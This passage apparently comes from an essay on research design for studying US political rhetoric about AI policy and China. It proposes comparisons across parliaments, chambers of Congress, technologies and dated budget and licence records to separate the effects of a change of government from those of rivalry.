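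To isolate the effect of a change of government, researchers would also have to account for how parties speak differently when in power. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, uses one model to compare party families and another to compare government with opposition. Researchers could also compare Democrats in the two chambers of Congress, because Senate Democrats lost their majority in January 2025, while House Democrats were in the minority both before and after. If both groups changed their usage equally, losing a majority probably wasn't the reason.

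Measuring the effect of rivalry also requires a comparison, because politicians were talking more about China on many subjects. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes such a comparison for computer science papers. Language about military and other dual uses became more common worldwide but declined in papers with Chinese affiliations, so a general trend could not explain the decline. American debates about AI policy could be compared with American debates about another technology in which China competes, such as biotechnology, or with AI policy debates in Britain, where people could download R1 just as easily but the government did not change that month.

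Finally, researchers could compare the results with dated records of budgets, staff, tests and export licences. If an agency's spending moved to Chinese models before its officials began describing safety as a contest with China, the new language can't have caused the move, though it may have helped justify it. Some of the evidence would be unavailable because part of the Pentagon's strategy and the National Security Agency's tests are classified.
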